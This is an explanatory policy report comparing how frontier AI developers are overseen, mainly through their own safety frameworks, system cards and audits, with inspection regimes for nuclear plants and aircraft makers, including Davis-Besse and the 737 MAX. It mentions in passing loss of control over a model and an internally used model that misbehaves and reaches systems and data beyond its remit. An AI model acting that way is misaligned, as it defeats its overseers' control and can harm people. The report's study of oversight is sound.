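# Frontier AI without an inspecting regulator: a comparison with nuclear power, aviation and medicines

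## What is inspection, and how does it differ from checking documents?

Nuclear power stations, aircraft factories and medicine plants need official permission to operate, and government inspectors visit them to compare what happens there with what the operator has written down. By contrast, governments and the public learn about safety practices at the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly from documents those companies write themselves. Words such as "audit", "review" and "oversight" are used for both arrangements, so the two are easy to confuse.

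A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. European Union law uses the word "provider". Definitions of the frontier differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at AI evaluation groups, universities and think tanks, includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. California's 2025 statute, SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), instead defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties fall on developers with yearly revenues above $500 million. A computing threshold lets a company work out before training whether a model will count as frontier, but unlike a performance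 threshold, it doesn't rise as the field advances unless somebody changes the law.

### What developers write down

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It typically sets out which capabilities would be dangerous, how the company tests for them and what safeguards they call for. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover the security of unreleased models and the risks from the company's internal use of them.

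Developers usually publish a report, often called a "system card", when they release a model. In California, the report must state the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize the risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

In an incident report, a company tells an authority that something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to notify California's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. On the form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may never see one.

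The developer writes all of these documents, but they still have some value. SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, so a dishonest developer runs a legal risk. That risk is real only if somebody can discover that a statement was false, which requires evidence beyond the statement itself.

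### Publishing, reading, auditing and inspecting

When a company publishes its promises, anyone can quote them back to it. Researchers can compare one developer's framework with another's, and employees can compare their own company's framework with what they see at work. But much of the relevant detail is confidential for good reasons, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and takes expertise to interpret. Public material also rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

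Sending the same material to an official adds a reader with authority, who may also see confidential parts. If the official only reads it, the result is documentary compliance, which means the company meets a rule by producing documents that the authority does not check against practice. A good reader can notice a missing chapter, or a figure that contradicts last year's, but she sees only the evidence the company has selected. The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), made this complaint about European law. They argued that the most demanding duties on AI providers rest on the providers' own declarations, and they asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about, for example, computing use and test results. The signatories campaign for stricter enforcement, but the gap they describe would exist under any regime in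 which officials only read what companies send them.

They were asking for verification, which means checking a claim against evidence that the party making the claim did not select. Brundage and colleagues use the word a little more loosely, to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. Selection matters because a company can mislead with genuine evidence, for example by handing over a thousand authentic records and leaving out one that contradicts its claim.

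An audit is a structured check by a party outside the company. The auditor is often a private firm or non-profit, and often the company pays. Audits vary enormously in depth, so knowing only that a developer has had one tells us very little. To distinguish them, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice in AI at the first level and consider the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

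The other difficulty is that outside auditors need the developer's permission to see non-public information. Developers generally grant access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what the auditor publishes. A well-equipped auditor may still learn more than a hurried official would.

Inspection is verification by officials with a legal right to see premises, systems, records and staff. Many people use the word more broadly. The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014), a guide for governments, counts any visit or check by authorised officials, on documents as well as on premises. By that definition, an official who reads a safety framework at her desk has carried out an inspection. News reports also use the word loosely. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) applies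 it to a power to evaluate models, which are only one part of how a developer manages risk. The narrower meaning is more useful for a comparison with nuclear power, aviation and medicines because it distinguishes inspection from checking documents.

Inspectors look for more than rule-breaking. Slovenia's nuclear inspectorate checks whether licence holders obey the law and whether they find and resolve their own safety problems, according to GOV.SI's *Radiation and Nuclear Safety Inspection*. A compliance document is poor evidence of the second, which depends on how an organisation behaves from day to day.

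### Licences and supervision

Inspectors in the older industries usually work within a larger system that tends to start with a licence, an official permission without which an activity is illegal and which the authority can suspend or withdraw. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *SSG-12 Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* describes a legal document that authorises the holder to create an installation and perform specified activities there. The OECD treats licences separately from inspection because authorities grant them before operations begin, but in practice the two support each other. The applicant makes promises to get the licence, inspectors find out whether it keeps them, and the threat of losing the licence gives the operator a strong reason to listen to the inspectors. SB 53 has no equivalent step. A developer must publish its report before or at the moment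 of release, but it doesn't need anybody's approval to go ahead.

Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can demand information and use their discretion about what to pursue. The idea comes from banking. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay by Wills for the research organisation GovAI, describes how bank supervisors review internal documents, interview employees at every level, evaluate new products before launch and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. Wills proposes a similar system for AI, in which the law would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing, unless the developer submits to supervision. He argues mainly that rigid rules would quickly go out of date because AI changes so fast, whereas supervisors can learn as they work and impose stricter requirements later if serious risks appear.

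Wills concedes that broad discretion can produce arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. He also concedes that supervisors may grow too deferential, particularly when the firms they oversee can offer them much higher salaries. He thinks careful design can contain these problems, which is plausible but depends heavily on whom the agency can hire.

Supervision and inspection overlap but are not the same. A supervisor may send inspectors to the site, or may spend years only requesting documents and reading the replies. In the second case the relationship is continuous, but the supervisor is still checking documents.

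### Six tests of inspection

A legal right to inspect can be strong or nearly useless, depending on its terms and the people who exercise it. Six questions help to assess how strong it is.

1. Do officials have a right of access without the company's consent? A company that can refuse entry is most likely to refuse when it has something to hide.
2. Does the inspector choose what to see? A company that picks the records and the interviewees will naturally pick good ones.
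3. Do inspectors come unannounced, or stay on site continuously? Advance notice gives people time to tidy up, and it is partly for this reason that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, bars power plant staff from announcing an inspector's arrival to their colleagues.
4. Do inspectors see the practice as well as reports about it? Written procedures describe what ought to happen, and busy people often do something else.
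5. Does the authority have enough skilled staff? An inspector who cannot follow the engineers' work has to take their word for it.
6. Can the authority order a fix or a stop? Without that power, even an alarming finding amounts to advice.

An agency might have only part of what inspection requires, such as an unlimited right of entry but too few people to use it. More access can also create risks. Officials who hold a developer's technical secrets become a target for hackers, as Wills notes, and a stolen model could itself do harm. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other fields, such as showing the most sensitive material only on site and only to part of the team. This reduces the risk, but it also means fewer people can spot a mistake.

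### One claim under four kinds of check

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that "all internal use of our strongest model is logged and reviewed". This promise matters because a company may never release a model it uses internally, which leaves outsiders with no product to test. A model that misbehaves inside the company may also be able to reach valuable systems and data.

If the developer only publishes the sentence, the public learns that the company has made a commitment. Employees learn this too, and one who knows the sentence is untrue can point to a specific statement. People outside the company don't learn what counts as "use", how many people do the reviewing, or whether any reviewing happens.

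An official who reads the framework and asks for the underlying policy would learn more. She might notice that the policy covers employees who type questions to the model but doesn't mention automated agents that run overnight. She could find that gap from the documents alone, but they wouldn't show her whether anyone had switched on the logging software.

An auditor working under contract could open the logs, talk to the reviewers, and send a marked request through the model to see whether it was logged and whether anybody looked at it. For the systems that the company agreed to include, this would go a long way towards confirming that requests are logged, and some way towards confirming that they are reviewed. Confirming that all requests are logged is harder, because even a flawless set of logs would not reveal a second route to the model that leaves no trace. Brundage and colleagues call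 this the completeness problem, the difficulty of confirming that a company has left nothing important out, and they regard it as the core challenge for audits at the higher levels of assurance. An auditor who suspects a second route can ask about it, but the company can reply that the contract does not cover it.

An inspector with the legal rights described above would not have to accept that reply. She could choose the dates herself and compare a sample of the logs with separate records of who used the company's machines. One unexplained mismatch would be direct evidence against "all". A clean match would prove less, because it would cover only the sampled dates and the company also keeps the machine records. She could also sit beside a reviewer to see whether "reviewed" means reading or clicking through a queue, though people work more carefully with an official in the room. Her findings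 would also go out of date, because AI systems change often. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and there is no reason why an inspector's conclusion should last longer.

### The position in December 2026

Frontier AI developers now have legal duties to report in California, the EU and elsewhere. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, gained the power to demand access to models (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, published shortly beforehand). Its first formal step, on 24 August, was to request information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Government institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for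 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release, by agreement with the developers.

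## What does a resident inspector at a nuclear plant do?

The NRC, the federal agency that licenses and inspects American nuclear reactors, stations at least two of its own employees at every operating nuclear power plant. These resident inspectors have an office on the site, can go almost anywhere the plant's staff can go, and usually live nearby. The plant's owner cannot refuse NRC inspection, whereas an AI developer can refuse to let a safety institute test its models.

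Resident inspectors spend much of their time watching work as it happens. According to the NRC, they visit the control room, read the operators' logbook and watch the operators run the plant. They look over equipment, observe tests and repairs, and check whether the owner has fixed the problems its staff reported. Employees can bring them safety concerns. They sometimes inspect at night or on weekends. When something goes wrong, they give the agency its first assessment.

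Being around workers helps inspectors notice things that wouldn't appear in a logbook. The NRC (2026) announced that its inspectors had found a "chilled work environment", a workplace where people hesitate to raise safety concerns, at the nuclear company Holtec.

### Why the inspectors moved in

Until the late 1970s, NRC inspectors travelled to the plants from five regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing for inspections and evaluating them afterwards, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a review by GAO, Congress's auditor. NRC staff conceded in a paper to the agency's commissioners that this approach required placing "considerable confidence in records", because inspectors had little opportunity to check a plant's activities directly.

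A trial began in 1974 with two inspectors, who each lived close enough to cover two sites. The commissioners approved the idea in 1977, and residents started work at the first 20 sites in 1978. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 slowed the programme at first, because the NRC diverted staff to deal with it. That September the agency had only 40 residents in place, against a goal of 49. It then planned for 135 at 63 operating sites within a year. By 1981 every operating site had a resident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC had about 150 in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

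An inspector who sees the same people every day may start to trust them too much. The NRC therefore limits a posting to seven years, discourages residents from joining social activities with plant employees, and makes them disclose any earlier relationships with the plant's staff or contractors. But the time limit also removes the inspector who knows the plant best.

Money is another possible source of influence. Industry fees covered about $546 million of the NRC's $626 million budget in 2004, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). But the government imposes the fees and the NRC assigns the inspectors, so a plant owner can't choose a more lenient one.

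### The right to walk in

The residents' legal rights come from a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.70 (*Inspections*). It requires the owner to provide office space on the site, which a senior NRC official must approve. The NRC is responsible for the furniture, supplies and communication equipment.

The owner must also give residents "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Other NRC inspectors have the same right if the regional office has named them as likely to visit. All of these inspectors must identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety, but they don't have to make an appointment or justify the visit to the manager.

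Plant employees and contractors may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. For example, the guard at the gate may not telephone the control room to say that an inspector is on the way.

### From a plant walk to an order

Since April 2000, the NRC has used its Reactor Oversight Process to determine what inspectors look at and how seriously to take what they find. The previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the agency's executive director for operations. Under the current process, every plant receives a common set of "baseline" inspections in seven areas, such as preventing accidents, protecting workers from radiation and keeping out saboteurs. Written procedures set the range of checks, and inspectors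 choose which pumps, repairs or records to examine within that range.

In 2000, the baseline programme took about 2,165 hours a year at each site. By 2025 it took just over 2,000 at a typical site with two reactors, or about 39 hours a week. Residents share that work with specialists from the regional offices. Those hours are few for a plant that runs day and night, and inspectors can only check a sample of what happens there. GAO found that plants typically wrote several hundred reports a month about problems that needed attention, far more than the inspectors could follow up.

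Suppose a resident on her morning walk notices a closed valve on a backup cooling pump, and the plant's drawings show that it should be open. She tells the operators, who have to correct the lapse even if it is minor. She then considers whether it is "more than minor". If it isn't, the public inspection report will normally leave it out.

If the lapse is more than minor, the NRC estimates how much it reduced the plant's safety margin and gives the lapse a colour. Green means very low safety significance, and white, yellow and red are progressively worse. The NRC rates many lapses green using a set of standard questions, while the others need a detailed risk evaluation. A lapse that left a pump unusable for three months would probably be rated worse than one that left it unusable for an hour.

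The plant's owner also reports performance indicators, such as unplanned changes in power and leakage of cooling water, and the NRC colours these too. The agency enters both sets of colours in its "action matrix", a table that determines how strongly it responds. A plant with only green results gets the baseline inspections. A white result leads to a supplemental inspection of the cause, and worse results lead to closer oversight.

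King reports that in ten years inspectors recorded 972 findings under the procedure for checking how plants identify and fix their own problems, more than under any other procedure. Only 12 were serious enough to be rated white, and none of those came from the special team that visited every two years to carry out this check. Inspectors were more likely to discover significant problems during daily inspections and follow-ups of selected issues, which is some evidence for keeping people on site.

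The NRC can enforce its findings with orders that change, suspend or revoke a plant's licence. It can also impose fines of up to $120,000 per violation per day (in 2004), although it doesn't normally fine plants for findings under this process. By 2004 it had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after discovering control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. An agency that rarely uses a power may still get results by threatening to use it, but it may also bargain, as the next case shows.

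### What the residents missed at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had resident inspectors throughout the years when acid was eating through its reactor's lid. GAO called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. At Davis-Besse, some of the water escaped through a crack in one of the tubes that pass through the reactor's lid, and the acid corroded the steel around the tube. In March 2002, workers repairing the tube saw it tip to one side. The plant's staff found a cavity about the size of a pineapple next to it.

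The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining that was not designed to withstand the pressure. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid would have held for another two to 13 months.

The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, although there were plenty of signs:

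- Unexplained leakage of cooling water rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. The owner, FirstEnergy, traced most of the increase to a faulty valve, but after the repair the rate stayed at 0.15 to 0.25. The NRC's limit was 1 gallon, so the agency didn't press the matter.
- Workers had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the reactor building. Between late 1998 and May 2001, they cleaned boric acid off them 28 times.
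- Filters in the radiation monitors normally lasted a month. They began to clog within weeks and sometimes within a day, and a laboratory found rust in them.
- In 2000, a FirstEnergy official said, he showed one of the residents a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The resident didn't recall seeing it, but told GAO he wouldn't have thought the condition significant at the time.

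The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the plant for neglecting safety problems, and it blamed the plant, the industry and the NRC for failing to learn from earlier leaks elsewhere. It also blamed the NRC for not putting together what its own people already knew. At the start of the 2000 refuelling shutdown, the senior resident had heard about acid on the lid. He assumed the plant would deal with it, so he did not follow it up or tell his supervisor.

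He hadn't been taught to recognize the danger. Every inspector the task force interviewed said they had received no training in boric acid corrosion. The NRC had an optional procedure for inspecting how plants controlled this corrosion, but inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. The agency cancelled it in September 2001, less than six months before the discovery.

The NRC also had too few inspectors at Davis-Besse. For about a year from November 1998, as the warning signs multiplied, the plant had one resident inspector instead of two. The NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting the plant in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at other single-reactor sites in the region. These totals predate the baseline programme, so they aren't directly comparable with the hours given earlier. Managers in the regional office were preoccupied with other plants that had known problems.

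Davis-Besse's good reputation made this easier to justify. GAO found that the NRC consistently rated FirstEnergy a good performer, and the plant's results were all green from April 2000 until the discovery. The new oversight process may also have hidden the problem, because it limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. Earlier reports had mentioned the leakage, acid and rust, but later ones didn't. The task force calculated that the leakage indicator would have turned white in 1999, but the NRC introduced it only after the leakage rate had fallen.

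FirstEnergy's internal auditors praised its engineers for making sure that workers had thoroughly cleaned the lid during the 2000 shutdown, although large deposits remained. The auditors had relied on a written report and had not looked at the lid or the videotapes of it. The NRC's resident inspectors were in a better position to find the deposits. They entered the reactor building seven times during that shutdown, but nobody had told them to examine the lid.

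In 2001, after inspections found dangerous cracks at a similar plant, the NRC asked owners to check their reactors by the end of December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March to check Davis-Besse. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency compromised on mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had no specific guidance for such a decision and that its risk estimate was too low. Even that estimate exceeded the risk the agency generally accepted.

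The NRC told GAO that it had to rely heavily on plant owners for complete and accurate information. It had a point, because even with residents on site it could see only a small part of what went on and needed the owner to be honest about the rest. The NRC also rejected GAO's recommendation to develop a way of detecting early declines in safety, saying this would draw it into managing the plants. GAO answered that it wanted the agency to analyse changes in performance, which seems a reasonable distinction.

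Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The NRC required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and gave its inspectors more training. It did not declare until 2009 that the company had dealt with the organisational problems behind the incident.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The NRC is now reducing its inspections by more than a third. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required it to look for ways to improve how it inspects. On 23 May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed it to revise its oversight process, reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". Inspectors had normally done more than the minimum number of checks in each procedure, but from July 2025 they aimed for the minimum. King proposed much deeper cuts in February 2026.

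| Baseline inspection area | Hours a year before the cuts | Hours a year proposed by King |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-solving, performance indicators and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The new total would be about 24 hours a week. The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March 2026 with some changes, which *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) sets out. They kept the team inspection of how plants fix their own problems, but made it smaller and less frequent. King wanted a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners chose every three years, which cuts engineering inspection from 280 hours a year to about 58. The final total may therefore differ from King's, although NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor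 Oversight Process* still gives the overall cut as 38%.

Each plant keeps its two residents, who will take on some of the work that visiting specialists used to do. Inspectors will do some checks remotely where documents and interviews are enough. In April, the commissioners also decided that by 2028 the NRC would stop leading the mock attacks that test a plant's security and would instead observe drills run by the owners, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

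The NRC's main argument is that plants have become safer while inspection hours have barely changed. King reports that events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60% over 25 years. Since 2020, emergency reactor shutdowns have occurred at roughly half their early rate, despite a slight recent rise. The average number of findings worse than green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before, though part of that drop came from changes in how the NRC rates security problems. Over the same period, baseline inspection hours fell by only 7%. Some inspections also took a lot of time and found very little.

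These improvements are real, and a regulator should take them into account. But as King acknowledges, they can't show how many inspection hours a plant needs. Plants may have improved partly because inspectors kept coming, and an inspection that finds nothing may still have encouraged the staff to prepare properly.

King's paper acknowledges that without large teams examining a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss hidden faults, and that fewer hours could delay the discovery of early signs of decline. Among its smaller changes, the plan cites survey data and the industry's good performance to justify spending less time reviewing boric acid corrosion, which damaged the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse.

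A higher threshold for recording problems may matter more than the hours. A fault in a safety system will generally count as more than minor only if it has had some actual impact. One that reduces the safety margin but leaves the equipment working will count as minor and will usually stay out of public reports. Owners must still correct minor problems, and the change should make inspectors' decisions more consistent. But the early signs at Davis-Besse were of this kind, and the NRC trusted the owner to deal with them. The signatory for Region III, the office that oversaw Davis-Besse, objected to the new threshold and refused to endorse King's paper. The NRC has not published the objection.

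Critics outside the agency also worry about its independence. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, a CNN report by Nilsen written before the vote, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane compared where the agency was heading to Japan before the Fukushima disaster, when regulators in effect let the plant police itself. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that plants had missed. The employee didn't expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but thought inspectors would overlook more. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, said a reduction wasn't wrong in itself if the agency carefully evaluated the results.

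The NRC plans to assess the changes by December 2028, and the commissioners have said it could adjust the programme again if safety declines significantly. It shouldn't judge this by the number of findings, because fewer hours and a higher threshold would lower that number even if the plants were getting worse. Emergency shutdowns are harder to overlook, but by the time they increase, the decline that inspectors are supposed to catch early will already have happened.

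## How do aviation regulators certify an aircraft and its factory?

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design, then the factory, and then each aircraft the factory builds before that aircraft can carry passengers. The NRC's resident inspectors mostly watch plants that are already running, whereas the FAA has the most influence before the manufacturer can deliver anything. But the FAA also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, an arrangement that failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

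### Approving the design

The first approval, the type certificate, covers the design. The manufacturer must submit the design, test reports and calculations to show that the aircraft meets the safety rules, according to the regulation reprinted by ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair companies.

Long before there are any test reports, the manufacturer briefs FAA officials on the proposed aircraft and the agency decides which rules the design must meet (FAA, *How it Works*, 2026). When the existing rules don't cover a new feature, the FAA writes "special conditions" for it. It increasingly does this for software and automated flight controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021).

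The manufacturer then drafts a plan for each regulation, stating whether it will show compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. FAA engineers judge whether the method is sound before they see the results. This makes it harder for a company to run several tests and submit only the one with the best result.

Once the manufacturer has built a prototype, officials compare it with the approved drawings in "conformity inspections". If the two differ, a successful test may reveal little about the design. According to ARSA's *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2025), the manufacturer must also complete ground tests, show that the structure meets the rules and give the FAA a flight test report signed by its own test pilot. These steps must be complete before the manufacturer flies the official certification tests, which the FAA authorises and oversees.

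eCFR's *§ 21.33 Inspection and tests* requires an applicant to let the FAA make any inspection and any flight or ground test needed to determine compliance. A company technically accepts this condition by choosing to apply, but it has to apply if it wants to sell an airliner.

A type certificate normally remains valid indefinitely. A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft can ask the FAA to amend the certificate, which usually takes much less work than certifying a new design. This avoids repeating old tests, but it can encourage a company to present a new feature as a small change.

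### Approving the factory and each aircraft

A production certificate lets the manufacturer build copies of the approved design. The company gives the FAA its quality manuals, factory layouts and organisation charts, and describes how it makes and inspects parts. Officials then audit the site's quality procedures and control of materials. The federal statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, also requires the FAA to inspect a copy of the aircraft and allows it to attach safety terms to the certificate.

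Officials can still inspect the manufacturer after approval. *§ 21.140*, a regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, gives them access to the manufacturer's quality system, facilities, technical data and products, and lets them witness tests, including those at a supplier's factory.

A manufacturer can build aircraft for a while without a production certificate, but the FAA must then inspect every one. FAA's *Production Certificates* warns that this may cause delays because the agency has limited resources, and that the FAA will normally stop these inspections six months after it approves the design. A production certificate lets the FAA check the production system instead of examining each aircraft in the same detail. This is probably the only practical way to oversee large numbers of aircraft, but it depends on the factory following its own manuals.

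Each finished aircraft still needs an airworthiness certificate. The FAA, or someone acting for it, must find that the aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. According to an archived FAA page, *Production Certificate*, a company with a production certificate can obtain an airworthiness certificate "without further showing", so this last approval depends heavily on the production certificate.

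After delivery, airlines and repair companies must report serious failures and defects. The FAA looks for patterns in these reports and can order operators to inspect, repair or replace a part. It can also ground an entire fleet.

### Company employees who act for the FAA

Delegation means that a regulator lets a company's own staff make official findings on the regulator's behalf. For example, a Boeing engineer might examine the wiring in a Boeing aircraft, decide that it meets the FAA's rules and sign the finding as the FAA's representative.

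Federal agencies relied on private individuals to help examine and test aircraft as early as the 1920s, before the FAA existed, and in the 1940s they began appointing manufacturers' engineers to approve certain work. In 2005, the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization, or ODA, which lets a company run a unit of employees who act for the agency. The FAA considers these employees legally distinct from their employer when they do this work. It can reverse their findings or withdraw the delegation at any time.

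The FAA delegates mainly because of the amount of work. In 2021, its certification service had about 1,350 staff to oversee about 1,600 manufacturers, the Congressional Research Service found. It also delegates because the engineers who know a system best usually work for the company that designed it. The FAA argues that delegating routine tasks lets its own engineers concentrate on new technology and the issues most critical to safety. In laws passed in 2012 and 2018, Congress encouraged the agency to delegate more. Manufacturers supported the expansion, while unions representing FAA employees worried that the agency couldn't oversee it properly.

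By March 2021, 13 companies could certify their own designs in this way. Boeing held delegated authority for all three approvals. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that about 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA, while the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, of whom 25 were engineers or technical project managers.

Boeing was handling 87% of the 737 MAX's certification by 2016, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Delegating that much can be safe if the FAA keeps the risky parts for itself, since most of the work on a modified aircraft is familiar. On the MAX, the delegated work included the flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes.

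Some of Boeing's representatives found it difficult to serve both the company and the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to congressional investigators, who published the figures in the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). World of Aviation reported that the same engineer sometimes worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA.

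### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In 2012, Boeing applied for an amended type certificate for the MAX, the 737's 12th derivative. The company was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model, and it wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

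On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing the 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing the 157 people on board.

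Boeing mentioned MCAS to FAA officials at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but didn't emphasise it, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The House committee's investigators found that much more important information stayed inside the company.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What happened at the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". | Investigators found no evidence that any of the four FAA representatives at Boeing who knew of the result passed it on. |
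| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training. An FAA representative at Boeing agreed. | Investigators found no evidence that the representative told the agency. |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. | Hours later, officials who didn't know about the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. |
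| 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. | The representative didn't tell the agency. |

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report in harsh language, but they acknowledged that the representatives did not always break FAA rules by staying silent. They also acknowledged that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, although federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, likewise concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but it found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

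This was close to documentary compliance, even though the FAA had broad rights to inspect and test. Officials could have demanded a simulator test of a faulty sensor at any point, but they first had to realise that MCAS deserved attention, and they depended on Boeing to tell them.

Besides delegation, the House investigators blamed poor communication between FAA offices, and found that the agency's managers had sometimes overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing. One such dispute was over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 43% of the FAA safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much.

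Better information did not prevent the second crash either. In late November 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit. It predicted about 15 crashes without a software fix. The FAA had already ordered airlines to give pilots new emergency instructions, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, when China, the EU and others had already done so.

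Many of the airworthiness certificates were wrong as well. Each stated that the aircraft matched its approved design, which included an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert didn't work on most of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and kept delivering the aircraft. One of the FAA's representatives at the company knew and didn't tell the agency.

### The 2020 reform law

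Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation but ordered the FAA to overhaul the programme and the way the agency oversees it. It prohibits companies from interfering with employees who act for the FAA, for example by putting undue pressure on them or giving them unrelated work. It also repealed parts of the 2018 law that had pushed the agency to speed up certification by delegating as much as possible.

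Manufacturers must now run a safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and reducing risks across the company. The FAA must also update its requirements for how cockpit controls and alarms work with pilots, an area where Boeing's assumptions about the MAX were wrong.

These are sensible changes, but they leave the FAA dependent on the companies for much of what it knows. Protecting an engineer from pressure helps her report a problem only if she recognises it. Safety management systems may even increase the dependence, because the FAA uses data from them to decide where to send its own people.

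The FAA did more of the certification work itself before it lifted the grounding of the MAX in November 2020. HSToday reports that the agency decided whether the design changes met the rules instead of delegating those findings to Boeing. The FAA also kept the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and promised in updates at the time to review each one in person.

Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Officials learn much less from witnessing a test in person if the company can influence how the participants behave.

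The watchdog made 14 recommendations in 2021 and still lists two as open. One of these is to update the rule for modified aircraft, under which the MAX was certified.

### The door plug and the production cap

In January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused doorway) blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The accident was nearly catastrophic and exposed sloppy work in Boeing's factories, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026).

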